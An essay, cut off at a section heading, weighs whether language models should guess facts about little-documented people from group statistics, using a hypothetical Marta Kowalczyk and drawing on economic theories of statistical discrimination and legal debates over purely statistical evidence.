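# When a language model knows nothing about a person: should it guess from group statistics?

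## What it means to guess about an unknown person

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their users often ask about other people, such as a new colleague, a landlord or someone named on an invoice. The model was trained on thousands of documents about a head of state, but on little or nothing about almost anyone else. When asked about someone it lacks information on, it can say that it doesn't know, or it can guess from what is common among people with a similar name, home town or job.

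When people treat someone according to the average of a group because information about that person is missing or poor, economists call it statistical discrimination. Edmund Phelps modelled it in 1972 with employers who judge job applicants. How closely a language model resembles such an employer, and whether it should, depends partly on how the model acquires facts about people.

### Where a model's facts about people come from

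In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the model so that it better predicts the next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate the whole distribution of language from them.

This process does not produce a file on each person. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 models on 200 individuals and found that models memorised more facts about people with a greater presence on the web, and that larger models memorised more. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into the training text and tracked the probability that the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised that probability slightly, but the gain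 faded unless the fact appeared again.

Several groups have measured how strongly a model's recall depends on repetition in its training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) links a model's accuracy on a question to the number of training documents that mention the same people, places and things. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that one model, nanochat, was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appear in more than fifty training documents as on questions whose answers appear in one to five. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Recall improved with the amount of literature on a topic, and in the 16 models they analysed most closely, topic frequency and model size together accounted for 60% of the variation. Larger models therefore recall more of the rare material,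 though they can't recall what was never in their training text.

Nearly everyone is a low-frequency person, meaning someone whom a model's training data mentions rarely or never. *Wiki people*, a database built from Wikidata, lists about 1.9 million people born between 1500 and 2010 who have an article in the English Wikipedia. Even if all of them were still alive, they would be fewer than one in 4,000 of the more than eight billion people living today. Many of the others have left some trace online, perhaps a staff page or a race result, but models are poor at recalling facts that appear in only a handful of documents.

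Next-word prediction does not make a model stop when it reaches a gap in its knowledge. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that for a rare fact a model can often score better in training by predicting a generic continuation than the true one. In their example, a model may call someone born in eighteenth-century France a peasant. That is a sensible guess about a random French person of the period, but it is unsupported as a statement about a particular one.

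### Marta Kowalczyk of Leeds

Suppose a user asks a chatbot where Marta Kowalczyk, who lives in Leeds, was born, what her job is and whether she has a criminal record. The model has no record of her. Suppose also that among women in Leeds with names like hers, 80% were born in Poland, 4% are librarians and 2% have a criminal conviction. Both the case and the figures are invented.

Each figure is a base rate, the share of a group that has some attribute. Of a thousand such women, 800 were born in Poland, 40 are librarians, and 20 have a conviction.

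A reference class is the group whose base rate someone applies to a person, and Marta belongs to many such groups. She lives in Leeds, where most residents were born in Britain. Her surname is Kowalczyk, and most people in the world with that name presumably were born elsewhere. Adding her age or street changes the class again, usually leaving fewer people in it and poorer data. Nothing about Marta herself determines which class is right, so the probability that she was born in Poland depends on which class someone chooses.

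If the model answers that Marta was born in Poland, it confabulates, meaning that it makes a specific, plausible statement without any record to support it. Smith and colleagues apply "confabulation" to errors of factual recall, while OpenAI uses "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods. It is more useful to call all such unsupported statements confabulations, even when they are true, and only the false ones hallucinations. If the model answers "Poland" without qualification for all thousand women, every answer is a confabulation, and the 200 wrong answers are also hallucinations.

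Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the predicted outcome happens. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a weather forecaster whose 30% forecasts are followed by rain about 30% of the time. They add that a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is also calibrated. In Marta's case, a model that gave "80% likely to be Poland" for each of the thousand women would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not tell one woman from another.

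### The replies open to the model

If a user asks where Marta was born, the model can state as fact that she was born in Poland. The user then can't tell that the answer is based on her surname.

It can instead hedge by answering that she was probably born in Poland, or that the chance is about 80%. Either answer is still a claim about Marta, made with less than full confidence. The model can also hedge by being vague. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. For Marta, "Somewhere in Europe" is more likely to be correct than "Poland", but less useful.

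A statement about the group alone, such as "most women in Leeds with that name were born in Poland", makes no claim about Marta herself and stays true even if she comes from Bradford. This distinction may make little difference in practice, since a user who has just asked about Marta will very likely apply the statement to her.

The model can also ask which Marta Kowalczyk the user means, or search the web. Both make sense because a name and a city may fit several women. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) give the example of a Jane Doe in Stuttgart and another in Nashville, and suggest that a model unsure which one a user means may rely more on inference than on memory. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, asking for clarification or admitting uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. A search helps if it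 finds something about the right woman.

Finally, the model can abstain by answering "I don't know". Models differ widely in how often they do this. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) gave models the names of 17,998 North Carolina voters and asked for each voter's race. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for about half of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 91%. Most of Haiku's missing labels were either outright refusals (21% of voters) or the answer "Unknown" (29%). "Unknown" implies that the evidence is too weak, whereas a model may refuse to label a person even when the name is a strong clue.

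A model can also guess about a person without being asked anything about them. Suppose a user asks for a letter to Marta, and the model writes "she" throughout, opens with a greeting in Polish and explains British council tax as if to a newcomer. The model has assumed where Marta was born and what her native language is without stating either. Because these guesses are unstated, they come without a hedge, and the user may not notice that there is anything to correct.

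There is some evidence, most of it indirect, that models guess about people from their names. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites 2025 work by Pawar and colleagues in which names triggered cultural assumptions and changed how models personalised their responses. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes a more controlled test. Researchers generated 211 short biographical texts in pairs that differed only in the person's name, then asked 19 models whether a description was more likely than not to be true of the person. The models were told to answer only yes or no, so a hint from the name could decide the answer. The paper concludes, as its title states, that models used in this way reproduce racial stereotypes. A forced yes or no is not quite the same as an assumption a model adds to a letter,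 but in both cases the name influences the output in a way the user didn't ask for.

*EconEvals* (2025) measured models' patience in economic choices and repeated the test with 36 different names for the user. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 12.3% with men's names, 13.0% with women's names and 12.0% with no name, which may mean that it treats an unnamed user as a man. But the gap between men's and women's names is under one percentage point, and no other model in the test showed a significant difference between the two.

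### Birthdays and birthplaces

How accurate a guess can be depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, such as the results of arithmetic, from arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. OpenAI gives the example of a program that has to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph. More photographs won't help, because there is no pattern to learn.

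Birthdays are patternless in the same sense, so a guess at one has roughly a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn. Their paper derives a lower bound on how often pretrained models make errors of this type. If the user had asked for Marta's birthday, any specific date would almost certainly have been wrong.

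Her country of birth is different, because a name partly predicts it. The best measurements are for a related attribute, race in the United States. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, sampled voters equally from four racial groups, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Given a full name and a county, Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the voter's self-reported race in 83.8% of cases in Florida and 83.5% in North Carolina. Without the county, its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. It also stayed accurate on synthetic names that appear in no voter file. This result is the most relevant to Marta, because a model can't have memorised a person who doesn't exist. The same seems to be true of nationality. According to *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026), language models predict it from names much better than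 earlier neural networks did, because of knowledge from pretraining.

Accuracy drops when groups share names. Dasanaike found that Gemini identified 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters on the Lebanese voter roll but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics. Pipal and colleagues show this even more clearly with Chinese given names written in Latin letters, many of which men and women share. For the most ambiguous names, always picking the more common gender would be right 55.5% of the time, and no tool did better than 52%. When the name is the only evidence, accuracy can't exceed the base rate, so even a more capable model could not guess Marta's birthplace with more than 80% accuracy.

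Staufer and Morehouse ran the closest thing to a test on ordinary people. They let 303 residents of the EU check what GPT-4o, now an old model, associated with their names. It was right about gender in 94% of the checks, native language in 77%, place of birth in 38%, occupation in 7% and date of birth in 4%. This order is what one would expect if the model guessed mostly from the name. The percentages are less reliable than the order, because participants chose which attributes to check, only 39 people chose place of birth and 30 occupation, and the test showed the model the first two characters of each true value. The model may also have memorized some of the answers, since participants reported 61% accuracy for things they had put or seen online and 32% for the rest.

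Staufer and Morehouse also distinguish "inferred" outputs, which stay the same across queries, from "guessed" ones, which vary. When there is no record of the person, both are guesses in the ordinary sense.

Marta's three questions fall at different points on this range. "Poland" is right for 800 of the thousand women. "Librarian" is right for 40, so even if it is the most common job among them, and therefore the best available guess about her work, it is wrong 96% of the time. Answering "no" to the question about a criminal record would be right for 980 women, which makes it the most accurate of the three guesses. That accuracy comes from the rarity of convictions in the group, and her name may contribute nothing to it. Answering "yes" would be wrong for the same 980 women and could keep Marta from getting a job.

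### Four positions

What should the model do with these numbers? There are four main answers.

- Guess: a group average is evidence about the members of the group, and a model that has such evidence should use it.
- Stay silent, because odds are not knowledge: a figure about women like Marta, however high, doesn't amount to knowing anything about Marta.
- Stay silent where a guess would wrong her: some conclusions about a person do an injustice if they rest on group membership, even when they turn out to be accurate.
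- Answer only above a threshold: the model should commit itself when its confidence is high enough, given how much worse a wrong answer is than none.

Part of the disagreement is philosophical. It is about whether a figure of 80% can ever justify an unhedged statement about one woman, and whether anyone owes Marta more than accuracy.

Other parts of the question are factual. The case for guessing is much weaker if the answers models give about unknown people don't follow real base rates. A confidence threshold is useless unless the model can detect that it has no information about Marta, because otherwise it will be confident when it shouldn't be. Guesses can also end up in training data. If the user posts the guess "Marta Kowalczyk, a Polish-born librarian" on a website, that page becomes a record of her based only on her name, and a later model may train on it.

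Defamation law can also apply to a false statement that Marta has a criminal conviction, and privacy law affects whether she can have an inference about herself corrected.

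## The case for guessing: group averages are evidence

The argument for answering "probably Poland" starts with the evidence the language model has about Marta Kowalczyk. It has no record of her, but it has her name and city, and in the invented example 80% of the women who share both were born in Poland. Using that figure makes a guess about her birthplace more likely to be right. Economists worked out decades ago how a rational employer should use figures of this kind.

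### Phelps's employer

*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) begins with a traveller in a strange town who has to choose between eating dinner at the hotel and eating somewhere else. A traveller who always eats out, without checking, discriminates against the hotel. Always eating out is still rational, even though the hotel's food would have been better on some nights, if the traveller believes that the hotel restaurant is worse at least half the time and if finding out about each restaurant takes too much time or money.

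An employer who sorts job applicants has a similar problem. Productivity is hard to see in advance, so the employer uses race or sex as a stand-in for the missing information. The employer's belief about a group may come from experience with earlier workers, or from the knowledge that its members grow up at a disadvantage. (Kenneth Arrow, whose version lets employers' beliefs make themselves true, reached the theory independently.)

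Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restate Phelps's mathematics in a simpler form. Let q be an applicant's true quality, meaning how productive he or she would be in the job. The employer can't observe q, but does observe a signal, y, such as a test score:

y = q + error

The error covers luck on the day and anything else that separates the score from the quality. It averages zero and has no connection with q. The employer also knows each applicant's group and the average quality in that group. If quality and error both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best estimate is

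E[q | y, group] = g·y + (1 − g)·(group mean)

The left-hand side reads "the expected value of q, given y and the group". It is the average quality of all the applicants from that group who got that score. The weight g measures the reliability of the signal:

g = var(q) / (var(q) + var(error))

Here var(q) is the variance of quality within the group, and var(error) is the variance of the test's error. With a perfect test, g would be 1 and the employer could ignore the group. As the test gets noisier, g approaches 0 and the estimate depends more on the group mean.

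Suppose group A averages 50, group B averages 40, g is 0.5 in both, and one applicant from each scores 60. The estimate for the applicant from group A is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55. For the applicant from group B, it is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50. The first applicant scored 10 points above the group average and the second scored 20 above, and when g is 0.5, half of such a lead is luck on average. An employer who ignored the groups would give both applicants the same estimate, and so would underrate people like the first, overrate people like the second, or do some of each.

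Without the test, g is 0, because a missing signal is equivalent to one with unlimited error. Everyone in group A then gets an estimate of 50 and everyone in group B gets 40, however much the members of each group differ. A language model with no record of a person is in this position.

The same reasoning works for a yes-or-no fact such as Marta's country of birth. If each woman counts as 1 if she was born in Poland and 0 if she wasn't, the group mean is 0.8, and this is the best estimate for each of the thousand women. We can check this by squaring the gap between the estimate and the truth for each woman, then averaging the results. An estimate of 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.16. A model that ignored the group and put the chance at 50% would have an error of 0.25. A flat "Poland" amounts to an estimate of 1 and has an error of 0.20. So Phelps's reasoning supports telling the user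 that Marta was probably born in Poland, but stating it as a fact needs further justification.

### Groups that leave few records

The formula can treat two groups differently even when their averages are the same. Near the end of the paper, Phelps briefly considers a case where test scores measure promise with more error for black applicants than for white applicants. Aigner and Cain find this case more realistic than Phelps's main assumptions. They cite evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used in American college admissions, predicted the grades of black students less reliably than those of white students.

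Suppose both groups average 50, but g is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. A person with a signal of 70 then gets an estimate of 60 in the first group and 55 in the second.

| Signal | Estimate when g = 0.5 | Estimate when g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 55 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 40 | 45 |

For a language model, the signals are documents that mention the person. Dozens of web pages about an engineer's career are a fairly reliable signal. If an equally good engineer has only two pages, the signal is poor, and a rational estimate would place her closer to her group's average. Engineers with so few pages are probably much more common in some places than in others. *Place Matters* (2025) cites work by Moayeri and colleagues, who asked models the same questions about different countries and found that their answers were consistently less accurate for Sub-Saharan Africa than for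 North America. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) found a strong bias towards English-speaking countries in GPT-4.1's knowledge. Neither result is about how reliable the signals are for individual people, but an engineer in Kampala is probably less well documented than one in Toronto.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found unequal weights of this kind in a hiring experiment. The model showed minimal average discrimination against minority groups, but it gave signs of productivity more weight for some demographic groups than for others. This fits the second case, although unequal weights can have causes other than unequal reliability.

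According to Aigner and Cain, the thinly documented group need not lose out overall. In the table, its high scorers lose and its low scorers gain, and the average estimate is 50 in both groups. Aigner and Cain define discrimination against a group as average pay that is out of proportion to average productivity, and this case does not meet that definition.

Aigner and Cain describe two situations in which the group does lose. In the first, employers dislike risk and mark down uncertain estimates. If var(q) is 100, the variance that remains after the employer has seen the score is 50 when g is 0.5 and 75 when g is 0.25. An employer who subtracts a tenth of that variance from the estimate values an average scorer at 45 in the group where g is 0.5 and at 42.5 in the group where g is 0.25. Aigner and Cain doubt that real employers dislike risk enough for this to explain much of the pay gap.

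The second situation is a cutoff. If an employer hires only people whose estimate is at least 60, an applicant needs a score of 70 when g is 0.5 and a score of 90 when g is 0.25. About 8% of the first group and 2% of the second would qualify, even though the two groups are equally able. A user who asks a chatbot for the ten best hydrologists in the world is also setting a high cutoff.

Aigner and Cain also consider groups whose averages really differ, as in the first example. They don't regard lower pay for the same score as discrimination by the employer, since by assumption the lower-paid group is less productive on average. In their view the injustice usually happened earlier, for instance in schooling. But if two people both have a true quality of 60, the one from group A will on average be estimated at 55 and the one from group B at 50, so equally able people get unequal pay. Aigner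 and Cain call this inequality "profoundly disturbing" and take some comfort that it shrinks as employers learn more about their workers, though a model may never learn more about Marta.

### Tastes and mistakes

Phelps's employer has nothing against black or female workers. Phelps contrasts this with the economist Gary Becker's theory, in which employers discriminate because they dislike a group. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey, explains that a worker's identity directly affects the employer's payoff in Becker's theory but not in statistical theories. In principle, if employers had a perfect test, so that g is 1, statistical discrimination would disappear, but an employer who dislikes a group would still avoid it.

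A language model has no profits to maximise, so "taste" applies to it only by analogy. But training can leave it favouring or disfavouring a group for reasons that have little to do with missing information. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models and found that they favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. It traces this pattern partly to the models' training. Phelps's argument can't justify such gaps in treatment just because they involve groups.

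Aigner and Cain insist that the theory is about employers who judge group averages correctly, and that an employer with a false stereotype is making a mistake. The defence of guessing therefore depends on the model's averages being roughly right. Some evidence on names is encouraging. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that when models invent authors for academic papers, the ethnic mix of the names roughly matches that of real academics. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, found that models infer ethnicity from names more accurately than the standard statistical method.

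The economist William Spriggs rejected the concept of statistical discrimination altogether. According to Quartz, he saw it as an example of racism creeping into economic theory, because it implies that bigoted beliefs could result from observing real differences between groups. His objection is a good reason to demand evidence for any claimed base rate. It applies less to a claim that somebody could check against a census, such as where women called Kowalczyk were born.

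*Statistical Discrimination* (Lever, 2016) defines discrimination to include distinctions that people draw between individuals in "thought, word and deed". By that definition, a chatbot's answer about Marta counts as discrimination, even though the chatbot hires nobody and even if no one acts on the answer.

### All judgement generalizes

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all judgement relies on generalizations, so nobody can follow the common reply to Phelps that people should judge individuals and leave groups out of it. Aigner and Cain make a related point when they ask whether a test score is a person's "own" characteristic or a reference to the group of people with that score. An employer who trusts a score of 60 relies on how other people with 60 turned out. Likewise, a model that reads a staff page and concludes that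 Marta is a librarian relies on staff pages usually being correct. On this view, a staff page is fundamentally the same kind of evidence as a surname, though much better.

Much of Schauer's case consists of ordinary examples. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), Schauer points out that people who buy a sports car pay the insurance premium of a typical sports-car owner, even if they could prove that they drive cautiously. Most people accept this. Most would also rather take investment advice from a retired federal judge than from a former used-car salesman. On laws against pit bulls, one of the book's main examples, the magazine adds that only 1% of American dogs were pit bulls, but the breed accounted for 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987.

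Schauer rejects generalizations that lack evidence as spurious. The example in the Harvard Gazette's *Schauer* (2003) is "Capricorns are self-confident". Even a sound generalization can get too much weight if it concerns a trait that is easy to see. Schauer imagines two airline passengers, a young Middle Eastern man and a northern European who belongs to a militia and has just left prison for an explosives offence. The second is probably more dangerous, but the crew can see the first man's ethnicity and not the second man's history. A chatbot could likewise rely too heavily on names, even if its figures about them are accurate. Nearly every request about a person includes a name, but many omit facts that would predict more, such as age or profession.

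Another argument, from Schauer, is that a fixed rule based on good statistics can be fairer than the discretion of officials, who may be prejudiced. Hinsch extends this to computers in *Differences That Make a Difference* (2022), arguing that computational profiling may protect fairness better than people do because AI systems don't rely on human stereotypes. This claim is hard to accept for language models, because they learn from human writing and the text-annotation experiment with paired biographies found that they reproduce racial stereotypes.

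Schauer and Hinsch both accept that statistical accuracy is not always enough. Schauer concedes that general rules produce injustices in individual cases, and Hinsch holds that even a correct profile can be unacceptable for reasons of procedural fairness or substantive justice. Their arguments therefore don't justify a model in guessing whenever it has a base rate, and they leave open the complaint that a guess fails to treat Marta as an individual.

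### The cost of ignoring base rates

Refusing to use group figures also leads to errors. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, illustrates this with an example from a CIA training text. A pilot reports that a Cambodian fighter fired on his plane. In tests, he correctly told Cambodian from Vietnamese fighters 80% of the time. But 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Of every 100 fighters he meets, he will correctly identify 12 as Cambodian and mistake 17 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. So his report of a Cambodian plane has a 12 in 29, or 41%, chance of being right. Most people who hear the story put the chance well above 50%, because they look at the pilot's record and neglect the base rate.

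Ignoring the base rate could seriously harm Marta. Suppose a background-checking service flags her as having a criminal conviction, and the service is right 80% of the time both for people with convictions and for people without. In the invented figures, 20 of the thousand women have a conviction. The service would flag 16 of them and 196 of the 980 women without one, so the chance that a flagged woman has a conviction is 16 in 212, or about 8%. The group average is the best evidence in Marta's favour here, and a chatbot that refused on principle to consider it might tell her landlord that she is probably a criminal.

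Gendler's second story counts against guessing. In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few black members, and nearly all of its many attendants were black, so the base rate supported her guess, but it was still wrong and insulting. A defender of base rates can answer that she used them badly. The attendants wore uniforms and Franklin wore a suit, which in Phelps's terms was a highly reliable signal that she ignored. This reply is fair, but it wouldn't help a black member who was dressed like the staff.

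Gendler concludes that people in a society structured by race must either fail to take in facts about how groups differ, and so reason worse, or take them in and use mental effort to control associations they reject. She cites experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues on "forbidden base rates", in which people accepted higher insurance premiums for riskier neighbourhoods until they learned that risk was correlated with racial make-up. Many of them, especially liberals, then refused to use the figures. Gendler considers this refusal a loss of knowledge, whatever its moral merits.

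Others think the dilemma is avoidable. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that people don't activate everything they have taken in, and that they can arrange their surroundings so that the biasing associations stay inactive. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* also rejects Gendler's conclusion. A developer might similarly train a chatbot to answer questions about women called Kowalczyk without applying the answers to any one of them. The user would lose some information about Marta, which is the loss Gendler describes. The association might also still affect the chatbot's writing when nobody asked for it, for example by adding a Polish greeting to a letter.

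### Useful guesses

Some tasks are impossible without a guess. A voice assistant that reads out a message from Marta Kowalczyk has to choose a pronunciation for her surname. In Polish the "w" sounds like an English "v" and the "cz" like "ch", so a program that applies English rules will get it wrong. *Basis Identification for Automatic Creation of Pronunciation Lexicon for Proper Names* (2014) cites a test in which a rule-based method averaged only 53% phonetic accuracy on proper names. It also describes a proposed remedy that copies how people adapt their pronunciation to where they think a name comes from. According to *What's in a Name?* (2007), research on identifying the language of a name began in speech synthesis for this reason.

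Guessing a patient's likely language can also help a hospital that has to contact them in a hurry. The hospital could have a Polish interpreter ready, and would lose little if the patient spoke only English. Guesses can also help uncover discrimination. Lenders and public bodies often don't record race, so researchers who want to know whether these organisations treat groups differently have to infer it from names and addresses. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) uses language models to generate lists of names typical of each group, and combines them with data on where the groups live. This gives a calibrated probability that each person belongs to a given group, which the researchers use to estimate disparities between groups. Nobody has to be told what race they are, and individual errors matter less because the aim is an estimate for the whole population.

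### Is a chatbot like an employer?

Phelps's employer has to hire or reject each applicant, so it can't avoid making some estimate, but a chatbot asked where Marta was born can say that it doesn't know. Much of the appeal of Phelps's argument comes from the employer's lack of an alternative, so the argument is less persuasive for a chatbot.

Declining to guess has consequences too, since a user who gets no answer may well guess from the surname anyway, perhaps with worse figures than the model has. Some tasks, such as pronouncing a name, also require a guess. But these arguments for guessing apply only in some cases. A letter can open with "Dear Marta Kowalczyk" instead of a guessed title, and no task requires a chatbot to guess whether she has a criminal record.

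Models don't always abstain when they can. *Beyond the Name* (2026) gave nine open-weight models résumés without names that still contained cultural clues. Even when the clues were faintest, the models tended to pick an ethnocultural group, and the share of correct identifications ranged from 8.6% to 69% across models.

Phelps's other condition, that information about the individual costs too much, is also harder to meet. An employer might need weeks to find out how good an applicant is, but a chatbot can ask the user a question or search the web in seconds. A defender of guessing can answer that a search for someone who is rarely written about often finds nothing or finds the wrong person, leaving only the group average. That seems right, but it makes guessing a last resort for when asking and searching have failed.

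The other main difference is who suffers from mistakes. An employer who misjudges workers loses money, and Aigner and Cain expect competition to drive such employers out of the market, so they assume that employers' beliefs about groups are accurate. Suppose a chatbot tells a landlord that Marta was born in Poland, when she was born in Bradford, and the landlord turns her down because he wants a British tenant. Marta loses the flat, though she wasn't part of the conversation. The developer loses nothing, and the landlord may never discover the error.

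The defender has two replies. The first is that employers don't bear all the losses from their mistakes either. When an employer rejects an able applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss, and the employer never finds out how well he or she would have done. Phelps acknowledged this harm, writing that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". Harm to third parties is therefore as much a problem for the original theory as for chatbots, though this hardly counts in favour of either.

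The better reply is that developers can penalise wrong answers in training, and courts can make companies pay for damaging falsehoods. But until someone does so, nothing plays the role of the competition that Aigner and Cain rely on, so there is no reason to take the accuracy of a model's group averages on trust. The penalty would also have to depend on the kind of fact, because mispronouncing Marta's surname would irritate her briefly, whereas wrongly saying she has a criminal conviction could lose her a job.

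## The case for silence: odds about a group are not knowledge of a person

Phelps's reasoning supports telling a user that Marta Kowalczyk was probably born in Poland. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that a base rate doesn't entitle anyone to drop the "probably" and state something about an individual as fact, even if the share of Polish-born women in her group were 99% instead of 80%. Most of the argument comes from the law of evidence, because a court that finds against someone states something about that person as fact, and the person is harmed if the court is wrong.

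### The gatecrashers and the blue bus

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagines a rodeo at which 499 people paid for admission but 1,000 are in the seats. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a spectator called A paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A didn't pay is therefore 0.501. A civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more probable than not, so it seems the organisers should win a suit against A. Cohen thinks that would be manifestly unjust.

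The same evidence would justify a judgment against everyone else in the seats. The organisers could then collect 1,000 admission fees while admitting that 499 people had already paid. A chatbot that answers "Poland" for each of the thousand women in Marta's group makes the same mistake, because it claims that all of them were born in Poland when the figures put the number at 800. It could answer "80% likely" for every woman without contradicting the figures.

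Cohen blames the assumption that the two sides' chances must add up to one, so that whatever one side lacks the other side has. He thinks the court should ask how strong a case each side has made, and both cases can be weak. With Marta, the model has a weak case for Poland and a weaker one for Britain, so "I don't know" fairly describes its position.

The other standard example is a real accident. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) recounts how a bus crowded Betty Smith's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts, at about one in the morning in January 1941. She hit a parked car and couldn't identify the bus. She sued Rapid Transit, which had the sole franchise to run a bus line on that street. The court held that the franchise wasn't enough evidence, even if "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" her claim. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, points out that Smith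 had offered no statistics, so the court must have found something other than non-numerical evidence lacking.

Philosophers usually discuss a simpler version of this problem. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases against the Blue Bus Company. In the first, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as one of the company's. In the second, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness and typically refuse to rely on the market share, and the odds can't explain the difference, because a finding against the company has a 30% chance of being wrong in both cases.

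### What the odds leave out

Thomson suspects that the missing element is a causal connection. In her example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night, and Red Cab owns six in ten of the town's taxis. If a witness reports that the taxi looked red, the taxi's color would explain the report. If Red Cab had held a party for its drivers that evening and it had become a drunken brawl, the party would explain the accident. The six-in-ten figure neither explains the accident nor results from it. Thomson calls evidence with the right causal connection "individualized."

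A birth certificate that names Kraków is individualized evidence that Marta was born there, because her birth there would have caused the entry. Her surname, Kowalczyk, is a harder case. Thomson accepts evidence that shares a cause with the fact in question, and Polish parents would explain both the surname and a birth in Poland. But they would also explain the surname of a woman born in Bradford. Similarly, Thomson's driver saw a taxi coming at her, which is individualized evidence of a taxi but not of a red one, because a green taxi would have looked just as much like a taxi. Marta's surname is individualized evidence that she was born or married into a family of Polish descent, but it doesn't distinguish a birth in Poland from one in Bradford.

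Enoch and colleagues use sensitivity in place of causes. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose someone has a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The draw is over, but the holder hasn't heard the result. Most people would deny that the holder knows the ticket has lost. Now suppose someone else, whose ticket had better odds, checks the winning numbers in a newspaper and doesn't find their own. Allowing for misprints, the chance that this ticket won is also one in a million, yet most people would say that its holder knows it lost. This second belief is sensitive, because the newspaper would probably have printed the ticket's number if it had won. The first holder's belief rests only on the odds, which would have been the same even if the ticket had won.

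If Marta was not born in Poland, her parents most likely moved to England before she was born. She would still be called Marta Kowalczyk and could live in Leeds, so a model guessing from her name and city would still answer "Poland". If the model had learned her birthplace from a staff profile, the profile would probably have listed an English town, and the model would have given that town as its answer.

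Philosophers have found many counterexamples to the idea that knowledge requires sensitivity, and Enoch and colleagues claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, all else being equal. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a different condition, safety, which roughly means that the belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019). The dispute makes little difference in Marta's case, because "Poland" fails both conditions. With 200 exceptions in a thousand, it could easily have been false.

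Martin Smith's explanation, in *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), depends on whether a mistake would need explaining. If a court blames the Blue Bus Company because of its market share and the bus turns out to be red, the mistake needs no explanation, since about 30% of such findings were bound to be wrong. If the court relied on an eyewitness who was wrong, people will ask whether the light was poor or the witness was lying. Smith says that evidence like the eyewitness's testimony gives a belief "normic support", which means that if the belief were false, the error would require an explanation. He thinks this support is what justifies a belief, even if a belief without it is more probable. If Marta's passport gave Kraków as her birthplace but she was born in Bradford, somebody must have made an error or forged the document. If the model had guessed "Poland" from her name, its mistake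 would need no such explanation, because she would be one of the 200. Enoch and colleagues find Smith's idea promising, but object that nobody has a good account of what calls for explanation.

Statistical evidence may also justify a degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence, without justifying an outright belief. Enoch and colleagues attribute this suggestion to Mark Schroeder, and Lara Buchak developed the distinction in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014). In her example, somebody has stolen a phone from a room that held only Jake and Barbara, and men steal phones much more often than women do. The owner may reasonably be far more confident that it was Jake, but shouldn't believe outright that he did it or blame him.

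On this account, someone can be 80% confident that Marta was born in Poland without believing that she was, and answering "Poland" would express the belief, not just the confidence. Users of a language model can easily confuse the two, because the model may give "Poland" a probability of 0.8 as the next word and "England" most of the rest, but they see only the word that the program picks.

### What a flat answer promises

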